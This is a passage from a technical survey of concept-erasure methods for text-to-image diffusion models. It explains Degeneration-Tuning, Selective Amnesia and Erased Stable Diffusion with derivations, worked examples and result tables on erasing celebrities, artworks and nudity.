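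The same loss had much less effect on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the older denoising network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Novello and colleagues counted 59 images with nudity before the edit and 50 after it, whereas the count for Stable Diffusion 1.5 dropped from 95 to 17. They trained the larger model more briefly, for 250 steps, because longer runs harmed other concepts, and used one example at a time because memory was short. The weak result may therefore reflect the limited training as much as the architecture, but the five-minute erasures of 2023 may not carry over to later models.

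## Degeneration-Tuning: training the concept's name on scrambled images

After Ablating Concepts, a prompt for Grumpy Cat produces another cat. *Degeneration-Tuning* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the erased concept's name produce meaningless patterns. It cuts pictures of the concept into tiles, shuffles the tiles, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the scrambled images.

They wanted something more reliable than negative prompts, which enter the sampler through the formula

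ε_θ(z_t, c, t) + λ · [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c_neg, t)]

where c is the user's prompt, c_neg is the negative prompt and λ sets its strength. If both are "spider-man", the bracket is zero, and the sampler follows the ordinary prediction for Spider-Man. The closer a request comes to the forbidden concept, the less the negative prompt does.

### Why destroy the coarse structure

The low frequencies of an image are its broad areas of light and colour, and the high frequencies are its edges and textures. Ni and colleagues argue that a prompt determines the low frequencies early in generation. Images without this coarse structure should then be easy to learn, and training the model to associate a concept's name with them should overwrite the concept.

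The argument starts from a mismatch between training, where a trace of the image remains even at the noisiest step, and generation, which starts from pure noise. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Stable Diffusion this trace is about 0.068 times the clean latent. Ni and colleagues call the gap Δ and infer that it holds low-frequency information about the kind of image in question, and that the prompt supplies this information during generation.

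They offer two pieces of evidence, both sample images. In the first test, they left the prompt empty, fixed the random seed and altered the starting noise. Multiplying the noise by 0.98 and adding 0.02 times a second draw, which shrinks its spread by about 2%, visibly changed what the picture showed. Mixing in a second draw without changing the spread altered the picture only slightly. This shows that the model is sensitive to the scale of its starting noise. The test provides little evidence about low frequencies, because rescaling shrinks the coarse and fine components equally, and none about prompts, because the prompt was empty.

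The second piece of evidence is a set of image sequences with the prompt "spider-man" and with an empty prompt. Broad shapes are the last to disappear as noise builds up and the first to appear in generation. This observation rests on one prompt judged by eye, but later work supports it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, analysed generation from 2,600 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that low frequencies recover faster than high ones. They also generated images from 30,000 COCO captions and removed the prompt partway. When they removed it for the last 30 of 50 steps, the images had a CLIP similarity of 0.971 to those generated with the prompt throughout. The similarity was still 0.838 with the prompt present for only the first ten steps, and 0.539 without any prompt. The effect was weaker in PixArt-α,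 a transformer-based model, where removing the prompt for the last 30 steps reduced the similarity to 0.744.

The evidence on Δ is mixed. Everaert and colleagues agree that the surviving trace is mostly low-frequency, but they link it to average colour and brightness, which are very different from a superhero's identity. Because the trace is absent at generation, Stable Diffusion struggles to produce very dark or very bright pictures, a fault that *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also describes. The premise that prompts act early is well supported, at least for Stable Diffusion, but this doesn't establish that scrambled images are the best way to overwrite a concept.

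### From generated images to scrambled ones

The procedure has three steps and needs no outside data.

1. The original model generates one set of images from the concept's name, such as "spider-man", and another from an empty prompt.
2. A program cuts each Spider-Man image into a 16 × 16 grid and puts the 256 tiles back in random order. The empty-prompt images stay whole.
3. Fine-tuning trains the denoising network on both sets, with "spider-man" as the caption of the scrambled images and an empty caption for the others.

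Suppose a row of eight pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the left half is bright and the right half is dark. Cutting the row into pairs and shuffling them can give 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each half now averages 0.5, so the division into bright and dark halves is gone, but every pair is intact. The average of the whole row is still 0.5. A shuffled picture likewise keeps its average colour, the component that noise affects least. Scrambling therefore removes an image's layout but not its lowest frequency, a detail left out of the argument about Δ.

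Degeneration-Tuning uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss. For each concept, Ni and colleagues trained on 900 scrambled and 1,200 empty-prompt images for 60 passes through the data. That comes to 126,000 training examples, counting repeats, compared with 800 for Grumpy Cat in Ablating Concepts. Each update was tiny, however, because the learning rate was 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the rate they cite for ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion.

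Ni and colleagues trained the whole denoising network because training only parts of it damaged the images generated from other prompts. When they trained only the cross-attention layers, "A man stands in the garden" gave the right content in harsh, unrealistic colours. When they trained only the residual blocks (the layers that process the image without reading the prompt), the images no longer matched the text. Grid size had much less effect, with FID on COCO captions between 12.59 and 12.64 for grids of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32. They chose 16 × 16 by looking at the scrambled images.

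### An anchor without a prompt

Zhang and colleagues list Degeneration-Tuning among the methods with a predefined anchor, but it has neither an anchor prompt nor a frozen network to supply the target. Its target is the noise added to the image, as in the noise-based variant of Ablating Concepts. The scrambled images are an anchor only in the sense that they define what the erased concept's name should produce. Ni and colleagues use the term "anchor images" for the images generated from the empty prompt, not for the scrambled images.

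Those empty-prompt images are the only preservation constraint. Ni and colleagues argue from probability that fine-tuning should find weights that fit both the scrambled images and the original training data. Since the original data is unavailable, they use images generated by the model in its place. But the generated images lack the captions that the original data had, so training on them protects the unconditional prediction without directly protecting the links between other words and their images. Selective Amnesia, by contrast, replays images of retained concepts with their prompts.

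For a single concept, even this rehearsal seems to matter little. With 900 scrambled images, varying the number of empty-prompt images made no significant difference to the sample images of other content. The very low learning rate may therefore be much of the reason other content is preserved.

### Results for six concepts

Ni and colleagues erased six concepts separately and then all six together by pooling their training sets. For each erased concept, they measured the FID between the edited model's images and the original model's, where a high value means the concept's old appearance has gone. For everything else, they generated images from 30,000 COCO captions and compared them with the real photographs. They also report the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures vary.

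| Erased concept | FID, erased concept | FID, COCO | Inception Score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 12.61 | 39.20 |
| Spider-Man | 385.38 | 12.64 | 38.77 |
| Superman | 371.64 | 12.53 | 38.94 |
| Monet | 355.20 | 12.60 | 39.12 |
| *Starry Night* | 360.02 | 12.62 | 38.73 |
| Emma Watson | 392.21 | 12.58 | 38.60 |
| Donald Trump | 381.71 | 12.70 | 39.01 |
| all six jointly | 391.54 | 13.04 | 38.25 |

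Erasing one concept left the FID on COCO almost unchanged. Erasing six jointly raised it by 0.43 and lowered the Inception Score by 0.95, according to the paper's table and abstract, though the running text gives 0.23 and 0.62. On the same captions, Ni and colleagues report an FID of 18.76 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 17.27 for Erased Stable Diffusion, a fine-tuning method without a named anchor.

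These scores show that the model can still generate everyday pictures, but they don't measure the effect on neighbouring concepts. The only check on those is a set of sample images for "spider" and "man", which look normal after the erasure of Spider-Man. The paper does not test Renoir after erasing Monet, or another actress after erasing Emma Watson. In sample images, the erasure extends to longer prompts that name the concept, such as "children play with superman" and "A cup with a superman logo".

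### What happens without the scrambling

To test whether scrambling is necessary, Ni and colleagues paired "spider-man" with ordinary, unscrambled images. The model still generated Spider-Man after they raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ and extended training from 100 to 200 epochs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it stopped generating Spider-Man but also stopped responding to text in general. Training on plain black, white or grey images also failed to remove Spider-Man.

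Ni and colleagues conclude that low-frequency content is harder for diffusion models to learn than high-frequency content. The failure with black and white images may have another cause. Everaert and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion cannot produce a solid black image even after fine-tuning only on solid black images, because of the trace left in training. This does not explain the failure with grey images, which have medium brightness.

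Ablating Concepts is stronger evidence that erasure doesn't always require scrambling, because its noise-based variant erased Grumpy Cat using unscrambled pictures of cats. Kumari and colleagues used an anchor close to the erased concept and different training settings from Degeneration-Tuning, so the two results are compatible. In Degeneration-Tuning, scrambling made erasure possible at a learning rate low enough to spare the rest of the model.

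### Erasing concepts one after another

Because requests to remove concepts rarely arrive all at once, Ni and colleagues also erased the six in sequence, starting each round from the previous round's model. FID on COCO was 12.64 after Spider-Man, then 13.10, 13.63, 14.21, 14.87 and finally 15.32, compared with 13.04 for joint erasure. The Inception Score ended at 35.71, compared with 38.25. Each newly erased concept disappeared as thoroughly as before, so erasing in sequence only reduced the quality of other images.

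Their explanation is a "butterfly effect", in which small flaws in the model's images grow from round to round. The rehearsal images come from the model itself, so if the edited model draws slightly worse pictures than the original, the next round trains on those pictures as examples of what to preserve. A simple check would be to generate the empty-prompt images once, from the original model, and reuse them in every round, but the paper does not report one.

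Another possible cause is that the weights drift further from their original values with each round. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) used Ablating Concepts to remove 12 styles or 12 objects, either in sequence or by restarting from the original weights and erasing all the requested concepts together. The sequential models soon lost concepts that nobody had asked to remove. Their distance from the original weights grew with every request, while that of the jointly trained models stayed nearly constant. Extra training does not explain the gap, because the sequential models still drifted further when both kinds had received about 2,100 updates for six concepts. Restarting preserves more of the other concepts, but every new request requires repeating all the earlier erasures.

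Longer sequences of erasures do far more damage. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After all 100 edits with Ablating Concepts, a classifier recognised none of the retained celebrities in the model's pictures, down from 70.6% for the original model. Neither later study tested Degeneration-Tuning, but its rise from 12.64 to 15.32 over only six concepts suggests that its damage also accumulates.

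### Moving and blending the edited network

ControlNet is an add-on that lets a user guide Stable Diffusion with a pose or an outline as well as text. Ni and colleagues replaced the denoising network inside it with their edited one, without further training. Given a pose, the combined system still drew a "robot-man" but not Spider-Man. Given an outline, it drew Taylor Swift but not Emma Watson.

However, mixing in even a small share of the original weights weakens the erasure. Ni and colleagues averaged the edited and original weights in different proportions and generated images of Spider-Man in a garden. The erasure began to weaken as the original's share rose from 1% to 5%, and weakened further at 10%. Lee and colleagues found a similar threshold in Ablating Concepts, where many concepts switched abruptly between present and absent as the blend changed. People who share image models often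 merge them, so a merge with an unedited model could accidentally bring back an erased concept.

### What the user receives

A person who asks an edited model for Spider-Man gets a meaningless pattern. This suits a developer who only wants to block the concept, because they don't have to choose an anchor and no one will mistake the result for the real thing. For the user, it is close to a refusal. When the pattern fills the picture, it also removes the other things the user asked for, such as the cup in a request for a cup with a Superman logo.

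Later researchers mostly treat such output as a fault. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) argues that after Elon Musk is erased, the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" should ideally produce a picture of some other human, and the model should still follow the rest of the prompt. Wu and colleagues counted it as a failure when the methods they tested turned the erased Tom Cruise into noise, because the intended replacement was "a person". Spillover also does more harm with a scrambled anchor. If erasing Grumpy Cat toward an ordinary cat also affects Persian cats, they may come to look like ordinary cats, whereas a concept that drifts toward scrambled images becomes unusable.

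A concept can be erased without ruining the image. *SPEED* (2025), which introduces a method for editing weights by formula, criticises a rival method, RECE, for turning Snoopy into an unrecognisable image. Human judges found SPEED's gentler edits about as successful as RECE's at removing Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob.

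## Selective Amnesia: substitute images, replayed samples and a penalty on weight changes

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) trains the model on captioned pictures of other content so that it retains that content, whereas Ni and colleagues used uncaptioned pictures. It also penalizes changes to weights that matter to the model's output. Both safeguards come from continual learning, the study of how to train a neural network on one task after another.

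A network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose task A abruptly, because training on B changes weights that A depends on. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed a remedy for this "catastrophic forgetting", and the remedy became one of the field's standard tools. Heng and Soh use the same tools for the opposite purpose, aiming to turn a model that can generate both A and B into one that generates only B.

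Selective Amnesia's derivation covers any conditional model trained by optimizing a bound on the likelihood of its data. These models include diffusion models and variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older kind of generator that decodes random numbers into an image. The method needs the trained model but not the original training data.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty on weight changes

Let D_f be the data to forget and D_r the data to remember. Training on both makes some weights θ more probable than others, and this distribution over weights is called the posterior. If the two sets of data are independent once the weights are known, Bayes' rule gives

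log p(θ | D_f, D_r) = log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_r) + constant

The goal is a model that has learned only from D_r, so Heng and Soh solve for that term:

log p(θ | D_r) = −log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_f, D_r) + constant

The first term on the right rewards weights that make the forgotten data unlikely. The second is the posterior given all the data, which nobody can compute for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation, approximates it near the original weights θ′, where it has its peak, by a downward parabola in each weight:

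log p(θ | D_f, D_r) ≈ −λ · Σ_i (F_i / 2) · (θ_i − θ′_i)² + constant

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how sensitive the model's fit is to that weight. To estimate it, Heng and Soh generate images with the original model, compute the slope of the likelihood bound with respect to the weight for each image, and average the squared slopes. The penalty lets training change weights that hardly affect the model's output, but strongly discourages changes to the others. For example, suppose λ is 50 and training moves two weights by 0.1 each. If F is 0.01 for the first weight and 4 for the second, the penalties are 0.0025 and 1.

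The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store for a network with hundreds of millions of weights. The method therefore keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. This loses information about how a change in one weight can offset a change in another. In the two-weight example from the first section, erasing the concept requires lowering the first weight by 0.5. Minimising a penalty that uses the full matrix for the two retained concepts would also raise the second weight by 0.176, which partly restores the neighbour's output, to 0.546. With only the diagonal, any change to the second weight increases the penalty, so that weight stays where it is and the neighbour's output drops to 0.44.

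*Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples* (2020) found another problem with using this penalty for forgetting. The Fisher information comes from the original model, so the penalty also protects weights that encode what should be forgotten. Heng and Soh probably avoid most of this problem in Stable Diffusion because they compute F_i from images generated from 5,000 random prompts, and few of those images are likely to show the person they erase.

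### Adding replayed samples

In preliminary experiments with the penalty alone, the model gradually lost its ability to generate the data it was supposed to remember. Heng and Soh therefore added generative replay, which Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*. In this technique, a generative model produces imitations of the old training data, and the developer mixes them into the new training instead of storing the originals. The overview *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls replay perhaps the most widely used approach in the field, but warns that a decent generator can be hard to train. Selective Amnesia largely avoids that problem because the model it edits is already a good generator.

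To fit replay into the derivation, Heng and Soh add log p(D_r | θ) to both sides of the equation. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes twice the log posterior given D_r, minus the log of the prior (the probability of the weights before any data). They treat all weights as equally probable in advance, which makes the prior a constant. Dividing by two gives

log p(θ | D_r) = ½ · [−log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_f, D_r) + log p(D_r | θ)] + constant

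If every term were computed exactly, the extra term would change nothing, since both versions equal the same posterior. It helps in practice because the parabola is only an approximation, and it becomes a poor one once the weights have moved some distance from θ′.

The exact posterior also doesn't favor forgetting. With a uniform prior, it depends only on how well the model fits the retained data, because the likelihood of D_f appears in both of the first two terms and cancels. The pressure to forget appears only after the parabola replaces one of those two terms. The derivation therefore motivates the three terms well, but it doesn't prove that the resulting model matches one retrained without the concept.

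### Why pushing the likelihood down fails

Under this formula, training still has to lower the likelihood of the forgotten data, which VAEs and diffusion models cannot compute. They train instead on a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Raising the ELBO raises the minimum possible value of the log-likelihood, but lowering it does not guarantee that the log-likelihood falls. For example, if the log-likelihood of an image is −100 and the ELBO is −105, training can push the ELBO to −500 while the log-likelihood stays at −100.

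Heng and Soh tried this with a VAE trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. After training to lower the bound for the digit 0, the model still generated zeros, and its other digits had become much worse despite the replay. In a VAE, the gap between the bound and the likelihood depends on the encoder, so training can lower the bound by making the encoder worse while leaving the decoder's ability to generate zeros intact.

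For a diffusion model, lowering the bound means increasing the noise-prediction error, much as in the baseline that Kumari and colleagues rejected. Heng and Soh's solution is also close to theirs: give the erased concept a new target. They choose a surrogate distribution q, which is the anchor in the form of a set of images, and *raise* the bound for those images under the erased concept's name. Written as an error to minimise, the final loss for a diffusion model is

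average over anchor images of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c_f, t)‖²
+ λ · Σ_i (F_i / 2) · (θ_i − θ′_i)²
+ average over replayed images of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c_r, t)‖²

where c_f is a prompt with the erased concept and c_r is the prompt that produced the replayed image. (The paper maximises the bound, and prints it for diffusion models without the necessary minus sign.)

The first line is the same as the noise-based variant of Ablating Concepts. Selective Amnesia adds the preservation constraint in the other two lines. The replacement also moves the method further from the posterior it started from, since nothing in D_r implies that "Brad Pitt" should produce an ordinary middle-aged man.

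### What the theorem guarantees

Heng and Soh support the replacement with Theorem 1, which assumes that the original model perfectly reproduces the distribution of real images of the erased concept. Under that assumption, the weights that best fit the anchor images paired with the erased concept's name give the real images an average log-likelihood no higher than the original weights did.

By Corollary 1, if the new weights fit the substitute images perfectly, the average log-likelihood of the real images falls by exactly D(p ‖ q), the KL divergence between the real images and the substitutes. The drop is therefore larger when the substitutes differ more from the real images. Suppose 90% of the images under an actor's name show his face and the rest show other men. The drop would be 0.37 if half of the substitutes showed his face, and 1.76 if only 10% did.

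The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate objective will not increase the likelihood, although Heng and Soh describe a guaranteed reduction. The likelihood would stay the same if the model failed to learn the substitutes and still reproduced the original images.

The theorem also concerns the best weights for the first line of the loss alone. In actual training, the penalty and the replay hold the model back from that optimum. The inequality still holds, but only because its proof doesn't use the anchor. A model that reproduces p perfectly gives the real images the highest possible average log-likelihood, so any other weights must do equally well or worse. The corollary is more informative, but it requires a perfect fit to the substitutes, which the penalty and the replay work against.

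Finally, no real model fits its training data perfectly, so the evidence for Selective Amnesia has to come from its experiments. In the example with the actor, suppose the original model draws his face only 30% of the time instead of 90%. Training on substitutes, half of which show his face, would then raise the average log-likelihood of the real images from −1.12 to −0.69. Nobody would choose such substitutes, and pictures of clowns, for example, would not cause this problem.

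### Erasing a digit and a class of photographs

The first experiments used small models with a fixed list of classes. The substitutes were images of uniform random noise, a choice supported by the corollary because noise is so unlike natural pictures. If erasure succeeds, an image classifier should therefore assign the erased class a probability of about 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes.

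On MNIST, the average probability that a classifier assigned to "0" for images the model generated as zeros fell from 0.967 to 0.058. The entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.10 to 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes.

The tests on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are more informative because Heng and Soh varied the parts of the loss. They erased airplanes from a diffusion model by training it for 20,000 steps, using 5,000 generated images for the replay and the Fisher information. FID compares generated images of the nine retained classes with real photographs. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in the real photographs they cover.

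| CIFAR10 model | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| trained only on the other nine classes | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – |
| λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| λ = 50 | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 |
| λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

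Without replay, FID rises from 9.08 to 126, and the retained classes are visibly ruined. The penalty matters too, since reducing its weight λ from 10 to 1 doubles FID. Heng and Soh call replay crucial, which is consistent with these results, though they tested removing it at only one value of λ. They did not test replay without the penalty, so the effect of replay alone is unknown.

With λ at 10 or more, the edited model has a better FID than both the original and a model trained without airplanes. Heng and Soh attribute this to slight overfitting, because precision rose while recall fell. The replayed images may also contribute. The model generated them with guidance, which tends to produce more typical, less varied pictures, and then trained on them for thousands of steps. On STL10, a similar set of larger photographs, the loss of variety outweighed the gain, with recall falling from 0.796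 to 0.713 and FID rising from 14.5 to 18.0. Heng and Soh suspect that 5,000 replayed images were too few, but did not test more.

The last column is harder to interpret. A weaker penalty should make erasure easier, yet with λ = 1 the classifier still gives "airplane" a probability of 0.700. Noisy images may explain this. In *Unleashing Uncertainty*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) reran Selective Amnesia on each of the ten CIFAR10 classes. For nine classes, their classifier failed to recognise the erased class in at least 98.6% of images. For birds the figure was only 1.8%, because the classifier labelled noise as "bird". Heng and Soh's classifier may have had a similar bias toward airplanes, in which case the high values in the table reflect the classifier more than any surviving airplanes.

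### Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie

Noise is a poor output for a prompt that names a person, so for Stable Diffusion 1.4 Heng and Soh chose substitutes that a user might accept. They erased Brad Pitt using 1,000 images that the model had generated from "a middle aged man", and Angelina Jolie using "a middle aged woman". They used GPT-3.5 to generate 5,000 random prompts, and used the images from these prompts for both the replay and the Fisher information. They trained the whole denoising network, with λ = 50, for 200 passes through the substitute images.

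The test used 20 images from each of 50 prompts containing the celebrity's name. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source program that recognises 2,306 celebrities, looks for a face and then estimates whose it is. The score below is the average probability it gave to the erased celebrity in images where it found a face. ESD-x is a version of Erased Stable Diffusion, a method with no named anchor concept.

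| | Brad Pitt: images without a face | Brad Pitt: score | Angelina Jolie: images without a face | Angelina Jolie: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.1% | 0.0047 | 11.9% | 0.0329 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.0201 | 32.6% | 0.0335 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.0752 | 4.4% | 0.0774 |

Because it uses an anchor, Selective Amnesia almost always produces a person, but the person resembles Brad Pitt more often than with ESD-x. A third of the ESD-x images have no detectable face, and some have nothing to do with the prompt. A developer worried about deepfakes may still prefer ESD-x because its images resemble Pitt less often, whereas one who wants prompts to keep working will prefer Selective Amnesia.

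The two aims need not conflict, however. By these numbers, Safe Latent Diffusion removes the likeness best and loses few faces. Heng and Soh observe that its faces tend to be distorted and suspect that the distortion is why the detector fails to recognise them, but they don't measure it.

The scores also vary widely between images. For Brad Pitt, Selective Amnesia's score has a standard deviation of 0.193, more than twice its mean of 0.0752, because most faces score near zero and a few score high. Heng and Soh inspected the five highest-scoring images and judged that only one might pass for him. They give no score for the substitute images themselves, so part of the mean could come from the detector mistaking ordinary middle-aged men for Pitt.

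To show that the user controls the replacement, Selective Amnesia also mapped the two actors to "male clown" and "female clown". The edited model drew realistic clowns in the settings the prompts described, such as a clown in a tuxedo for "Brad Pitt in a tuxedo". In a similar demonstration, "van gogh style" produced pop art. The evidence for both is sample images, which show that such mappings are possible but not how reliably they work.

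### Nudity

Nudity is harder to erase than a celebrity because many prompts lead to it without naming it. Heng and Soh erased four prompts, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", using images of "a person wearing clothes" as substitutes. They trained only the layers outside cross-attention, as the Erased Stable Diffusion paper recommends, because those layers affect the image whatever words the prompt contains. Training ran for 500 passes.

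One test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, with one image per prompt. The other used 1,000 images generated from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The NudeNet detector counted exposed body parts, and the table adds up all its categories, including armpits, bellies and feet. ESD-u is the version of Erased Stable Diffusion that trains the same layers as Selective Amnesia did here.

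| Exposed body parts detected | I2P prompts | "a photo of a naked person" |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 809 | 3,845 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (trained on filtered data) | 555 | 2,785 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 204 | 1,363 |
| ESD-u | 133 | 254 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 768 |

Selective Amnesia cut the count by 80% when the prompt contained "naked", but by only 64% on I2P, where it fell behind Safe Latent Diffusion. Heng and Soh found that most of the I2P prompts that still produced nudity contained no explicit term but referred to artistic styles or figures associated with nudes. The model had learned a new meaning for four words, and this carried over only partly to prompts that evoke nudity without using them.

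NudeNet's counts are rough. It flagged 16 of Selective Amnesia's I2P images for female genitalia, but six of these showed none on inspection. It also often labelled male breasts as female. The gap between Selective Amnesia and ESD-u is still large on both tests, and Heng and Soh conclude that their method suits "local" concepts, such as a named person, better than "global" ones like nudity.

### Concept leakage

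Erasing Angelina Jolie slightly changed the model's pictures of Jennifer Aniston, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan stayed almost the same. Heng and Soh call this "concept leakage". They suggest that the model associates Aniston with Jolie more strongly because both are women of similar ethnicity.

The same spillover can be useful because it extends the erasure to prompts that don't name the person. Jolie plays the title character in the film *Maleficent*, and after the edit, a prompt for a realistic portrayal of that character produced the substitute woman or clown.

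Training only the cross-attention layers removed the leakage in the samples, and Aniston looked as she did in the original model. But it also made the erasure less likely to extend to prompts like the one for *Maleficent*. Heng and Soh recommend training all layers for broad coverage and only the cross-attention layers when other people's likenesses must stay intact. They base this on a few images and leave properly measuring the trade-off to later work.

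### Does replay protect the rest of Stable Diffusion?

On CIFAR10, 5,000 replayed images can include many examples of each of the nine retained classes, but in Stable Diffusion the same number has to represent everything a user might ask for. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), who introduced SPM in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, object that a few thousand prompts are a small and possibly biased sample of what the model knows, and that relearning them therefore distorts the rest. Heng and Soh do not test this in their celebrity and nudity experiments, because they report no FID or CLIP score for unrelated prompts.

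Lyu and colleagues used Selective Amnesia to erase Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the edited model's images with the original's. FID was 53.6 for Mickey Mouse, 75.7 for dogs and 47.4 for "legislator", a word they picked as unrelated. When they erased Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob as well, the FID for "legislator" rose to 185.3. The erasure of Snoopy was also weak, with his CLIP score falling only from 74.4 to 64.6. They were testing a rival to their own method, but an independent benchmark also suggests that Selective Amnesia damages other concepts.

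In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one per model, using Heng and Soh's settings and the same middle-aged substitutes. The share of images in which a detector found the celebrity fell from 62.8% to 0.2%, a more thorough erasure than the original paper's scores suggest. But FID on COCO captions rose from 13.2 to 23.7, whereas Ablating Concepts raised it to only 13.9.

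They also tested words that CLIP places close to each erased concept, and counted how often the model still drew them correctly. Across all the kinds of concept in the benchmark, this share fell from 59.2% to 13.1% with Selective Amnesia and to 52.8% with Ablating Concepts. Erasing Pikachu, for instance, reduced the number of successful images of a yellow bird from ten out of ten to two. Selective Amnesia has the most elaborate preservation constraint of the three 2023 methods, yet it did far more damage than Ablating Concepts, which protects little beyond its anchor. Longer training is a likely reason. Ablating Concepts stops after a few hundred steps, before the weights can change much, whereas Selective Amnesia makes 200 passes and relies on the penalty and the replay to limit the damage.

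### Cost and the choice of substitute

Heng and Soh list the time needed to compute the Fisher information as their first limitation. The bound for a diffusion model is a sum over all its time steps, so every sample requires many runs of the network. Spartalis and colleagues measured 1,227 minutes for this calculation on CIFAR10, about seven times as long as the fine-tuning that followed. For Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh report about 20 hours of training on four A6000 graphics processors, and say that two processors and six hours gave similar results in preliminary runs. Moon and colleagues, who counted every stage, report 476 hours on a single A6000 for each celebrity, compared with one hour for Ablating Concepts.

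It may be possible to approximate the Fisher matrix with less computation. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models allow a rank-1 estimate that adds almost no computation. This estimate describes the whole matrix by a single direction in weight space, so unlike the diagonal it keeps some information about how weights act together. The paper developed it for ordinary continual learning, where the aim is to forget nothing.

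Heng and Soh did not ask human judges whether the erased celebrities were still recognisable. They warn that someone could use the method to erase historical events from a model. A developer also has to choose the substitute for every concept by hand. The only guidance is the corollary, which favours images as different from the concept as possible, regardless of the damage they might do to the model's other output.

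## Methods that name no anchor: Erased Stable Diffusion, All but One and ANT

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) does not require the developer to choose an anchor concept. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion using only the name of the concept to be erased. They computed the training target from the original network's predictions for that name and for an empty prompt.

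### Pushing a prediction away from the concept

ESD aims to make an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of generating an image x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows the erased concept c. The edited model should generate x with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where η sets the strength. With η = 1, an image that has a 1% chance of showing the concept gains a factor of 90 over one that has a 90% chance.

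Bayes' rule turns P(c | x) into P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x). Training needs the slope of the logarithm of the whole expression, because a network's noise prediction is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of noisy latents. P(c) doesn't depend on x, so it drops out, and the target becomes

ε_a = ε_θ′(z_t, ∅, t) − η · g,  where g = ε_θ′(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, ∅, t)

The difference g is what the prompt adds to the unconditional prediction. Classifier-free guidance amplifies it during generation, whereas ESD subtracts it.

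Suppose a latent consists of two numbers. The frozen network predicts noise of (0.3, 0.4) for the empty prompt and (0.9, 0.2) for the erased concept, so their difference g is (0.6, −0.2). The target is (−0.3, 0.6) with η = 1 and (−1.5, 1.0) with η = 3. Guidance still applies after training, so if the unconditional prediction hasn't changed, the guided noise at s = 7.5 and η = 1 is (−4.2, 1.9). The original model would give the same result with a guidance scale of −7.5.

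The ESD target is an extrapolation, so it is not guaranteed to lead to a natural image. An anchor's target, by contrast, is the original network's prediction for an actual prompt, so it leads to pictures the network could already generate. For example, with a_t = 0.8 and a noisy latent of (1, 1), the clean estimate is (1.025, 0.95) for the empty prompt and (0.575, 1.1) for the concept. The ESD target gives (1.475, 0.8), which is the concept's estimate reflected through the empty prompt's. If the first coordinate never exceeds 1.2 in the latent of a natural image, no average of such latents can equal that estimate.

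ESD may not stay within the images that the original model could generate, even though its starting formula only reweights those images. ESD applies the formula separately at every noise level, and combining the slopes of noisy distributions does not generally give the slope of the reweighted distribution with noise added. Ordinary guidance also extrapolates and works well in practice, but it moves toward something the user has named, while ESD only moves away from a concept.

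Training takes 1,000 updates, each on one example. For each update, the network being edited partly denoises a random latent using the erased concept's prompt. The frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that latent, and the update moves the edited network's prediction toward the target. ESD's objective has no term that holds the latent noise of retained concepts steady, although Zhang and colleagues list ESD among the methods that do this.

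### What ESD erases and what it damages

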